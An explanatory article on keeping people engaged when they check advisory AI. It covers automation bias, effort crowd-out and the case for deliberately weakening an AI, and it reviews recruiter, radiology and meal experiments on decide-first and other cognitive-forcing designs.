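# Deciding before seeing AI advice, and other ways to keep people engaged without weakening the AI

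## What problem are these designs meant to solve?

Advisory AI is software that recommends an answer and leaves the final decision to a person. Radiologists use it to mark suspicious spots on scans, recruiters to screen job applications, and fact-checkers to sort true statements from false ones. The person stays involved to catch the software's mistakes and to use knowledge it lacks. That job gets harder as the software improves, because someone with little to correct loses both practice and alertness. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that it now applies to AI agents. Some economists have concluded that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions. Other researchers keep the AI as accurate as possible and change when, or whether, people see its advice.

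In a small hospital experiment reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in twenty brain scans. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program and once without. When they had the AI, they looked at its marks before the scan itself.

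With the AI, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, and the share of real aneurysms that readers found rose from 88% to 97%. But the researchers had picked the scans so that half of them had at least one false alarm from the AI, and on those scans the three least experienced readers did worse with the AI. They rated the vessel as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings when reading alone but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark on the screen, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they asked for rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly clear" rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. Readers remarked afterwards that having AI results at hand promotes complacency. Many also assumed that the vendor had tuned the program to miss very little, so they worried little about what it might overlook.

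### Why checking stops seeming worthwhile

Nobody in that experiment needed to be lazy for this to happen. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put the reviewer's position into a few symbols. The AI errs with probability $p$. The person chooses an effort level $e$ between 0 and 1, and catches an AI error with probability $q(e)$, which rises with effort. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the person misses it, so the accuracy of the pair is

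$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e)).$$

Checking therefore adds $p\,q(e)$ to accuracy. A reviewer who catches half of all AI errors adds 10 percentage points if the AI errs in 20% of cases, but half a point for the same work if it errs in 1%.

Paying people for correct answers doesn't get around this. Suppose the employer pays $R$ per correct answer and effort costs the person $c(e)$. The person raises effort until the extra pay equals the extra cost, $R\,p\,q'(e) = c'(e)$, which means that the employer has to offer

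$$R = \frac{c'(e)}{p\,q'(e)}.$$

If the AI's error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the reward has to grow tenfold to motivate the same effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who first worked out a version of this result, call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin and colleagues extend it to every payment rule that depends only on accuracy. More complex rules may slow the growth in pay, but pay still rises without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

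The model leaves out a good deal because it assumes a person who knows the AI's error rate and cares only about money and effort. Two of the radiologists in Munich, for instance, felt they would have to follow up on an AI alarm for legal reasons even when they doubted it. Still, people who supervise AI agents describe much the same drift away from checking. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) saw less value in continued checking after repeated success, and one recalled starting to "put in more effort" again only after a citation to a nonexistent article.

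This fall in human effort as AI advice becomes more reliable is called effort crowd-out. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but that this only slightly reduced the quality of their own judgement.

### A hundred cases

Most of the other terms fit into one table. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person sees its advice and accepts or rejects it. The numbers inside the table are invented.

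| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 80 (correct decision) | 5 (underreliance) | 85 |
| AI is wrong | 10 (overreliance) | 5 (correct decision) | 15 |

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when the person and the AI work together. Here it is 80 + 5, or 85%.

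The AI alone also scores 85%, so someone who accepted all hundred answers without reading them would have done just as well. This person caught five errors but rejected five correct answers, so the checking left the score unchanged. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field, makes the general point that people who follow an accurate AI on everything can score well, but they are complying with the system rather than telling its good advice from its bad.

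An improvement in team accuracy is just as ambiguous. The score would rise to 88% if the person in the table rejected only two right answers instead of five, or if they caught eight AI errors instead of five. Only the second change would make them a better check on the AI, but as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) observes, the accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether someone has begun to take more good advice or has become better at spotting bad advice.

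The balance between the two errors varies widely by setting. In the question-answering contest that *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) analyses, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from the AI, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Underreliance was the bigger problem there, though both rates were low. Overreliance was much worse in a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures show how far people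 can follow bad advice but don't estimate how often they do so in a clinic.

Bad advice can do harm even when advice helps on average. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after feedback from the AI when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those two figures held everywhere, the feedback would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about a quarter of the time. An employer who looks only at the average will see an improvement and may never notice the harm done when the AI is wrong.

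People are drawn to the AI's answer partly because of when they see it. The first answer a person sees or gives pulls their later judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. In an AI-first workflow, people see the advice before they have judged the case, and Mitchell and colleagues note that they are then more likely to agree with it, which contributes to overreliance. In a decide-first workflow, people record their own judgement before seeing the advice. This keeps the AI's answer from coming first, but it may anchor people to their own answer instead, which contributes to underreliance.

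When such a table is built from real data, *accepting* advice and merely *agreeing* with it look the same. In many of the 80 cases in the top left corner, the person may have given the same answer without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when a person's initial decision already matches the advice. Researchers therefore like to collect a first answer, show the advice, and then collect a final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected decisions in sequence, so much of what researchers know about overreliance may come from people who were already deciding before they saw the advice.

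### Weaken the AI, or change when its advice appears

If people put in less effort when advice is reliable, one response is to make the advice less reliable. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that an organisation that wants its staff to put in effort may do well to invest less in the AI's reliability. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* concludes similarly from Bastani and Cachon's work that firms may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The best-known evidence is Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which recruiters with a 75% accurate AI outperformed recruiters with an 85% accurate one.

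Deliberately making an AI less accurate or less informative puts the person working with it at a disadvantage. If the weakened AI errs in 25 of the hundred cases in the earlier example instead of 15, the person has to catch ten errors without rejecting any good advice just to match the stronger AI working unchecked. Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to change. In the theoretical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), a better AI can lower joint performance when people overrate it, but joint performance rises as the AI improves when people judge its ability correctly.

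The other response keeps the AI at full strength and changes when and how its advice appears. Even the recruiter experiment leaves room for this. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* stresses that Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend simply deploying worse models, and suggests interfaces that get people to engage before a recommendation appears. There are five main designs:

- Decide first: the person records a judgement, and only then does the advice appear.
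- Wait: the advice appears after a fixed delay, whatever the person does in the meantime.
- Ask for advice: the advice stays hidden until the person requests it, so that working unaided remains possible.
- Earn access: the software unlocks its full help once the person has done some of the work, such as stating a position and one argument for it.
- Selective display: the person sees the AI's advice, or its uncertainty, in some cases, and sees nothing or a simplified signal in others.

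Several of these designs are forms of cognitive forcing, a step built into a decision to interrupt quick acceptance and prompt deliberate thought. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues among the evidence that making an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice can reduce overreliance. However, people tend to find the most effective forms of cognitive forcing frustrating.

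### What counts as engagement

Engagement is the work that a person does on a case. Researchers can time it, as Kim and colleagues did, or measure how much information the person opens. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to click buttons to reveal the sections of each CV, and the software logged the clicks. Researchers can also count the AI errors that the person catches, or take the AI away later and see how well the person does alone. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) reports a two-part experiment on how working with an AI affects people's own skill at marking faces in images afterwards.

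These measures often disagree, and time is probably the most misleading. In Kim's study, the most experienced readers finished each scan about 36 seconds sooner with the AI, and their ratings of the false alarms didn't get significantly worse, so they seem to have saved time without checking less well. The least experienced readers saved about 64 seconds per scan, but their ratings did get worse. Someone measuring only time would have concluded that both groups were less engaged.

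Effort can also move from one part of a job to another. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested an earn-access design with 398 people, who wrote an essay and then, without AI, looked for errors in AI-written passages on the same topic. Compared with people who had an ordinary chatbot from the start, those who had to unlock the AI's text generation spent longer writing and less time looking for errors, and their total time was about the same. They also sent the chatbot more prompts. Whether they were "more engaged" depends on which measure is used, but their accuracy per minute in finding errors was the highest of any group, which suggests that the early effort wasn't wasted.

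Clicks are an unreliable sign of engagement because an interface can force them. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) studied students who received AI suggestions on their writing. Making them judge each suggestion separately added steps but didn't make them more critical, whereas asking them to write down a reason did.

The number of errors caught is the measure closest to what the person is there to do, but a good AI makes very few errors. At a 1% error rate, a hundred cases contain about one. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest planting known errors and checking whether the reviewer finds them. Yin and colleagues go further and attach pay to the planted errors. If a share $\rho$ of the cases carries a planted error, and a risk-neutral person earns a bonus $b$ for each one they correct, that person works until $\rho\,b\,q'(e) = c'(e)$. This condition doesn't include the AI's natural error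 rate $p$, so effort no longer collapses as the AI improves. The drawback is that the AI's output is deliberately wrong in a few cases, which makes this a very mild version of weakening the AI.

Later unaided skill takes the longest to measure, and the other three measures can't replace it, because a person might catch errors today using skills they no longer practice.

### Two meanings of full accuracy

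The claim that a design works "at full accuracy" can refer to the accuracy of the AI alone or of the person and AI working together. With all five designs, the AI would still get 85 of the 100 cases right by itself, because the designs change only what the person sees and when. No design guarantees that team accuracy is preserved.

Suppose the person in the table switches to a decide-first workflow and becomes more independent. They now catch nine of the AI's 15 errors instead of five, but they also stick to their own first answer more often and reject 12 pieces of good advice instead of five. Although the person is more engaged and working harder with the same AI, team accuracy is now 73 + 9, or 82%, three points lower than before.

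The AI's accuracy on its own is a useful benchmark for people working with it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studied workers whose AI was right 85% of the time. No worker could match the AI alone and all of them gained from its advice, but the paper counts a collaboration as successful only if the worker with the AI beats 85%. If they score lower, the AI would have done better with nobody checking it, and the reason for keeping a person involved has to be something other than accuracy, such as accountability or maintaining skills.

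So a design that leaves the AI at full strength succeeds if it keeps people as engaged as a weakened AI does and the team is at least as accurate as it would be with either the weakened AI or the same strong AI showing its advice from the start. A design compared with only one of these could pass even if it was less accurate than the other. A direct test needs three groups of people: one with a weakened AI, one with the strong AI showing its advice from the start, and one with the strong AI under the new design. Dell'Acqua's experiment had the first two groups, and the experiment by Su and colleagues had the last two.

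## Why might a weaker AI lead to better decisions?

The case for weakening an AI starts from effort crowd-out, which Athey and colleagues study with a standard economic model of authority in organisations. A worker must choose among several projects whose values are unknown at first. One is the employer's favourite, one is the worker's own, and some are so bad that nobody wants to choose blindly. A worker who puts in effort $e$ learns the values with probability $e$. The AI learns them with probability $E$ and then recommends the employer's favourite. The employer and the worker both know $E$.

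Suppose the worker has the final say. If they have done the work successfully, they pick their own favourite, and if not, they fall back on the AI's recommendation. A better AI is a better fallback, so they try less hard. To put numbers on this, let the employer's favourite be worth 100 to the employer and the worker's favourite 80. The worker values their own favourite at 1 and the employer's at ½, and effort costs them $e^2/2$. Their best choice is then

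$$e = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}E,$$

and the employer can expect $80e + 100(1-e)E$. That comes to 80 with no AI and only 72 with an AI that succeeds 40% of the time. The AI has to succeed more than 80% of the time before the employer gains anything from having it.

In this example, though, the employer does best by either using the best AI available or removing it altogether. Weakening it only partway, from a 60% AI to a 40% one, would lower the expected value from 74 to 72.

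Athey and colleagues show that the employer always prefers a better AI if the worker's effort falls slowly enough as the AI improves, or if the worker's interests are so far from the employer's that their effort isn't worth much. The first condition seems to hold in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that AI advice reduced effort too little to justify hiding the advice.

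The worker's effort in the example also depends on who has the final say. With the 40% AI, the worker chooses an effort level of 0.8 when they decide but only 0.6 when the AI does. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, Susan Athey suggests letting people decide even in some cases where the AI would decide better, because being in charge motivates them to pay attention. That would keep people working without making the AI less accurate. The model also allows for a much stranger choice, an "antagonistic" AI that recommends options the worker particularly dislikes, so that the worker puts in effort to avoid depending on it.

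### A model of when to check

Dell'Acqua's model removes the conflict of interest. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good, and wants to be right. Suppose half of all candidates are good. The AI gives each candidate a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density $a s^{a-1}$ and other candidates' scores follow $a(1-s)^{a-1}$, where $a$ is the AI's precision. At $a=1$ both groups have the same distribution of scores, so the score carries no information. As $a$ grows, good candidates' scores concentrate near 1 and the others' near 0. A recruiter who accepts every candidate scoring above ½ and rejects the rest is right with probability $1-(1/2)^a$, which is 75% for $a=2$ and 87.5% for $a=3$.

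After seeing the score, the recruiter believes that the candidate is good with probability

$$P = \frac{s^{a-1}}{s^{a-1} + (1-s)^{a-1}}.$$

The recruiter can go with the score and be right with probability $P$ or $1-P$, whichever is larger, or put in effort and find the right answer for certain. A right answer is worth 1 and effort subtracts $C$, so putting in effort is worth $1-C$. The recruiter therefore puts in effort only when $P$ lies between $C$ and $1-C$.

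Take $C = 0.1$. The recruiter checks a candidate whenever they are less than 90% sure. Let $t$ be the low score at which $P$ reaches 0.1, so that

$$\left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^{a-1} = \frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

Mistakes happen only on candidates the recruiter doesn't check. A good candidate scores below $t$ with probability $t^a$, and a bad candidate scores above $1-t$ with the same probability, so the team's error rate is $t^a$. With $a=2$, $t$ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%. With $a=3$, $t$ is 0.25 and the error rate is about 1.6%.

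| Precision $a$ | AI alone | Cases checked | Team accuracy | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% | 0.98 |

About 5% of the unchecked decisions are wrong with the 75% AI, compared with 2.6% with the 87.5% AI. But the recruiter leaves three times as many cases unchecked with the better AI, which more than cancels out the lower error rate. Once the AI is good enough, its accuracy makes up for the reduced checking, so team accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves.

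The recruiter isn't making a mistake by putting in less effort. Every improvement in the AI leaves them better off, because the effort they save is worth more to them than the accuracy they lose. Only someone who cares about accuracy but doesn't have to make the effort, such as an employer or a job candidate, has a reason to want the weaker AI.

The example also assumes that effort always produces the right answer, which is why an AI with no information at all does best. Dell'Acqua chose this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that the same tension would remain if effort were less than perfect, but it can become very small. Suppose checking gives the right answer 95% of the time and costs 0.05, so that the recruiter checks the same cases as before. The team is now more accurate with the 87.5% AI (96.4%) than with the 75% AI (95.0%). When the checking thresholds are held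 fixed, the weaker AI leads to higher team accuracy only if checking gives the right answer more than about 98.6% of the time.

### The recruiter experiment

Real recruiters are far less accurate than that on the task Dell'Acqua gave them. He hired 181 freelance recruiters, who charged about $40 an hour on average, to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He told them to select candidates purely on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which candidates were above the bar. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

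Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The two imperfect AIs were algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. The near-perfect one reported the true answer. Recruiters learned from the instructions how accurate their AI was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, and found out after each one whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback, and only these counted in the analysis. After 19 people who failed an attention check were dropped, this left 5,184 decisions.

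The table adds his estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score on the ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

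Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 9 to 10 seconds longer on each application than recruiters without AI, depending on which background characteristics the analysis adjusts for. But they didn't open significantly more of the CV than recruiters with the 85% AI (p = 0.29, or 0.49 with further adjustments). They may have thought harder about the same information, or spent the extra time puzzling over advice they didn't trust.

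This doesn't quite match the model, in which people work hardest with no AI and do less as the AI improves. In the experiment, recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and those with the 75% AI spent much longer than either group. So the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, but there's little sign that the better one made them work less. The extra time also fell, from 12.5 seconds in the first half of the scored applications to 7.8 in the second.

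The accuracy results are much less impressive. On the yes-or-no decisions, recruiters with the 75% AI were about one percentage point more accurate than those with the 85% AI, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p ≈ 0.5). The difference is clearer on the ten-point scale (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with the further adjustments), which combines each decision with how confident the recruiter was. But a group can score higher on that scale by being more confident in its correct decisions, without making more of them. Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent an extra 17 to 19 minutes per hundred applications, and got about one more decision right if the one-point gain is real.

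The near-perfect AI produced by far the best results, even though its users ignored it in 15% of cases after reading that it was right more than 99% of the time. Neither of the other two AI groups came close to the 85% that the better of their two AIs would have scored alone. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues from this that the recruiters, if anything, relied on the AI too little, and that the employer should leave them out of a simple prediction task like this one.

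The published averages give a rough idea of where the decisions went wrong. If the AIs were exactly 75% and 85% accurate on the scored applications, then out of every hundred applications:

- With the 75% AI, recruiters caught about 24 of its 25 errors but rejected about 23 of its 75 correct recommendations.
- With the 85% AI, they caught about 8 of its 15 errors and rejected about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations.

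The figure of 24 out of 25 seems too high for people who are right only 72% of the time on their own, so these numbers are approximate at best. But they show why neither group beat the better AI alone. The recruiters with the 85% AI accepted more wrong advice, as the argument about falling asleep predicts, but underreliance caused more than twice as many of their wrong decisions as overreliance.

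Recruiters' experience seems to have mattered, though splitting them by experience leaves small groups. Among the 72% who described themselves as experienced, the 75% AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points and the 85% AI raised it by 1.0. Among the rest, the 75% AI raised it by 0.4 points and the 85% AI by 2.5. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced people are more likely to depart from the AI's advice, and more likely to add something when they do. He also writes in his summary that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better over time. But its benefit was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, so any learning must have happened during the practice round.

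Another problem is that the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" and having made "a few mistakes", but the 75% AI as performing "well" and having made "some mistakes". Collins points out that this makes it impossible to tell whether recruiters were responding to the AI's accuracy, the stated percentage or the adjectives. He suspects the accuracy difference wouldn't replicate, though he is more optimistic about the effects on time and effort. The study was still an unpublished working paper when he wrote in December 2024, and there seems to be no direct replication yet.

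None of the four groups received the advice late, had to request it, or made a first judgement before seeing it, so the experiment can't show whether any of those designs would have worked better than the weaker AI.

### When does a better AI make things worse?

Recent theory suggests that the case for weakening an AI depends on fairly specific assumptions, including how much effort checking takes. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study people who see AI advice and then decide how much more information to gather. In their model, people can gather as much or as little information as they like, and the effort required depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. Under these assumptions, when there are only two possible answers, AI advice never lowers the quality of decisions, and a more informative AI is never worse than a less informative one.

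Suppose someone finds it worthwhile to keep investigating until they are 90% sure of an answer. If the AI's advice leaves them 70% sure, they continue until they reach 90%. If it leaves them 95% sure, they stop there, better off than they would have been alone. The advice never leaves them below 90%. In Dell'Acqua's model, the same person can instead become completely certain through a fixed amount of effort. If advice makes them 92% sure, they decide the effort isn't worthwhile and stay at 92%, when without the advice they would have reached 100%.

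For a yes-or-no choice like the recruiters', the two models lead to different conclusions about whether a weaker AI could ever help. Real work probably involves some of both kinds of effort. Opening a section of a CV takes one click however sure the recruiter already is, which is closer to a fixed amount of effort, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

With three or more possible outcomes, advice can do harm even in the model by Chen and colleagues. In one of their examples, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from a treatment, 30% are mildly ill and gain 1, and 60% would lose 3 because the treatment is unsafe for them. Without AI, the doctor orders some tests, and the average benefit per patient is 0.364 before counting the cost of testing. If an AI identifies the severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients and no longer finds it worthwhile to test anyone else,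 so the average benefit drops to 0.300. The doctor is better off because the savings on testing outweigh the lost benefit, but the mildly ill patients whom the tests would have found go untreated.

Chen and colleagues prove that whenever advice can do this kind of harm, some way of gradually improving the AI first lowers the quality of decisions and then raises it. They also show that advice can't make things worse when the task is to put cases into categories, every correct label is equally valuable, and the effort of getting information follows the standard formula they use. Under the same formula, when some labels matter more than others, harm requires at least four categories. In their worked example of that harm, the loss is small, about 0.6%.

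All of this assumes that people know how good the AI is. Qi and Wang ask what happens when they don't. In their model, a worker has a limited number of hours and tries to complete as many projects as possible. Suppose that each takes one hour to set up. The AI attempts it and succeeds with probability $1-\exp(-k)$, where $k$ measures the AI's capability and grows with its size. The worker then spends $t$ hours reviewing and correcting the result, so that successful projects per hour come to

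$$\frac{1-\exp(-(k+t))}{1+t}.$$

Spending more time on each project makes it more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A worker without AI does best by spending about 1.15 hours on each project after setting it up, which produces about 32 successful projects in 100 hours. With an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, a worker who knows its success rate cuts that time to about 0.8 hours and produces about 36. But a worker who thinks the same AI succeeds half the time does no work on projects after setting them up, and gets through 100 projects, of which 20 succeed.

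In the full model, workers misjudge how quickly the AI's capability grows with its size, so their error increases as the AI gets bigger. If they overrate the AI enough, total output falls over some range of sizes even though the AI keeps improving. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. Their remedies include telling workers how good the AI is, which doesn't require weakening it, and making workers bear part of the cost of using it, so that they take more care over each project.

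People may also misuse a good AI for reasons unrelated to effort. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that extra information can hurt people who misjudge how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. Someone who treats the AI as an independent second opinion when both have mostly the same evidence will end up too confident. In the model in *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024), the decision-maker prefers the AI to turn out wrong, either to look superior or to share the blame. A less accurate AI can then improve the outcome because the decision-maker relies on it less.

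Whether people can tell where an AI fails may matter more than its overall accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) predicts that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones more reliably. Similarly, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative concludes from Bastani and Cachon's work that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can focus their checking on the weak spots. Making an AI worse at every task doesn't offer this advantage, because the extra errors could be anywhere.

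### Objections to weakening an AI on purpose

An organisation that weakens its AI is knowingly giving people avoidable wrong advice, and they will follow some of it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on a set of questions where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study in which AI predictions strongly influenced nurses' ratings of intensive-care patients, making some ratings better and others much worse.

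A defender of weakening can reply that an AI should be judged by the final decisions people make with it. If a hospital's staff make fewer mistakes overall with the weaker AI, fewer patients are harmed, even though the software gives more bad advice. This reply is reasonable where the evidence supports it, but weakening the AI still leaves some patients worse off than they would have been with the better one, and someone would have to justify that to them.

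Dell'Acqua also compares a less precise AI to blind auditions, in which orchestras make fairer decisions by hiding the player from the judges. Hiding information is easier to defend than adding errors. But weakening an AI removes information about what people are trying to judge, whereas the screen in an audition hides something that shouldn't affect the decision.

Deceiving recruiters about the AI's accuracy is a separate problem. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was, and his model shows why an employer who wanted to weaken an AI would also need to tell them. The next table uses the earlier example, with $C=0.1$, but the recruiter can be wrong about which AI they have.

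| Actual AI | What the recruiter believes | Cases checked | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 50% | 93.8% |
| 87.5% | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 87.5% | 75% | 73% | 99.9% |

Secretly weakening the AI gives the worst result in the table, because people relax as if they still had the good one. The best result comes when an employer keeps the better AI but falsely tells recruiters that it's the worse one. Dell'Acqua proves a general version of this, in which underrating the AI never makes decisions worse, but he notes that the proof assumes effort always gives the right answer. Without that assumption, the result can easily fail. In Qi and Wang's model, workers who underrate the AI spend too long on each project, and this never increases the number of successful projects, although the employer may still profit because it pays for the AI by the project.

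Collins suggests making people more cautious by giving the 85% AI the more modest description that Dell'Acqua used for the 75% one, while leaving the true percentage in place. That would be honest, because an 85% AI does make "some mistakes". If it kept recruiters working, the employer wouldn't need to weaken the AI. Telling people that the AI is right 75% of the time would be a lie, and it would probably lose its effect once they noticed how often the AI was right.

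An organisation may worry most about liability. If a weakened AI contributes to a missed tumour or an unfair rejection, the organisation will have to explain why it held back a system that would have been less likely to make the error. It could answer that the stronger AI also carries legal risk, because knowingly letting staff approve its output without checking would be hard to defend. But to justify choosing the weaker AI, it would need good evidence that its staff make better decisions with it. For the recruiters' yes-or-no decisions, that evidence is a difference of one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

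## Does deciding first stop people from accepting wrong advice?

Deciding first is one form of cognitive forcing, which doctors were using long before AI. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis often has the knowledge they need but settles too quickly on an explanation that seems to fit. In 2003 Pat Croskerry wrote about "cognitive forcing strategies" that interrupt this habit. With a checklist, the doctor goes through possibilities they might otherwise skip. In a diagnostic time-out, they stop and reconsider before acting. Some strategies require them to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis.

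Medical schools also try to warn doctors about bias in advance, through courses and simulations. But *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) notes that cognitive bias is hard to teach. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites clinical studies in which a forcing step at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than such teaching did.

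They then applied the idea to AI advice. Many designers had hoped that explaining each recommendation would help people spot the bad ones. But Buçinca and colleagues argue that, because reading every explanation critically takes effort, people instead form one general opinion of how good the AI is and apply it to every case. The mere presence of an explanation can also increase trust. A forcing step gives people a reason to think about each case.

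### What a first answer changes

Deciding first avoids anchoring people to the AI's answer and shows them when they disagree with it. A doctor who has already written "pneumonia" will notice the conflict when the AI's answer is "heart failure", but might never have realised they disagreed if they had seen that answer first. Buçinca and colleagues expected such conflicts to make people curious about the AI's reasons. Mitchell and colleagues note that people don't easily switch from quick to careful thinking in the middle of a task, so asking early may also be easier than interrupting later.

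In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing the AI's output, but they warn that accountants can then anchor on a mistaken estimate. Compulsory checking can also become a formality. Experiments have found that some accountants are already averse to AI advice, so making them more independent could lead them to reject more good advice. Huang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their procedure improves judgement.

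A little algebra shows how much depends on what people do when they disagree with the AI. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a person working alone is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the person keeps their own answer with probability $k_r$ if it's right and $k_w$ if it's wrong. Team accuracy is then

$$ha + h(1-a)\,k_r + a(1-h)(1-k_w),$$

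which is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

$$h(1-a)\,k_r > a(1-h)\,k_w.$$

If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time, they disagree on 36 of every hundred questions, and the AI is right on about 25 of those. To do better than the AI alone, the person has to be at least 2.4 times as likely to keep their first answer when it's right as when it's wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they have to be about eight times as likely. Someone who always keeps their first answer scores 70% however accurate the AI is.

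Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an early experiment on deciding first in 2019. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people made better decisions when they saw the algorithm's recommendation after deciding alone than when they saw it first. But people predicting loan defaults with the algorithm's help still did worse than the algorithm by itself, so deciding first didn't help them enough to satisfy the inequality above.

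### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed answers from 199 of them. Each question showed a photo of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing would get the ingredient right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

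The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 18 of the 24 scored questions (75%). In the other six, it suggested replacing the ingredient that had the next most carbohydrates, which never had many.

Each person answered two blocks of 12 scored questions and had a different design in each block. In one condition there was no AI. In two others, which the tables below call ordinary explanations, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately, along with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of these two versions also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining conditions were forcing designs:

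- Update: the person answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message claimed for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.
- On demand: the suggestion stayed hidden unless the person clicked a button.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
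| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people were more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient with a forcing design as with ordinary explanations, but still much less likely than people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would raise accuracy across all the questions, but the difference was only one point and wasn't statistically significant.

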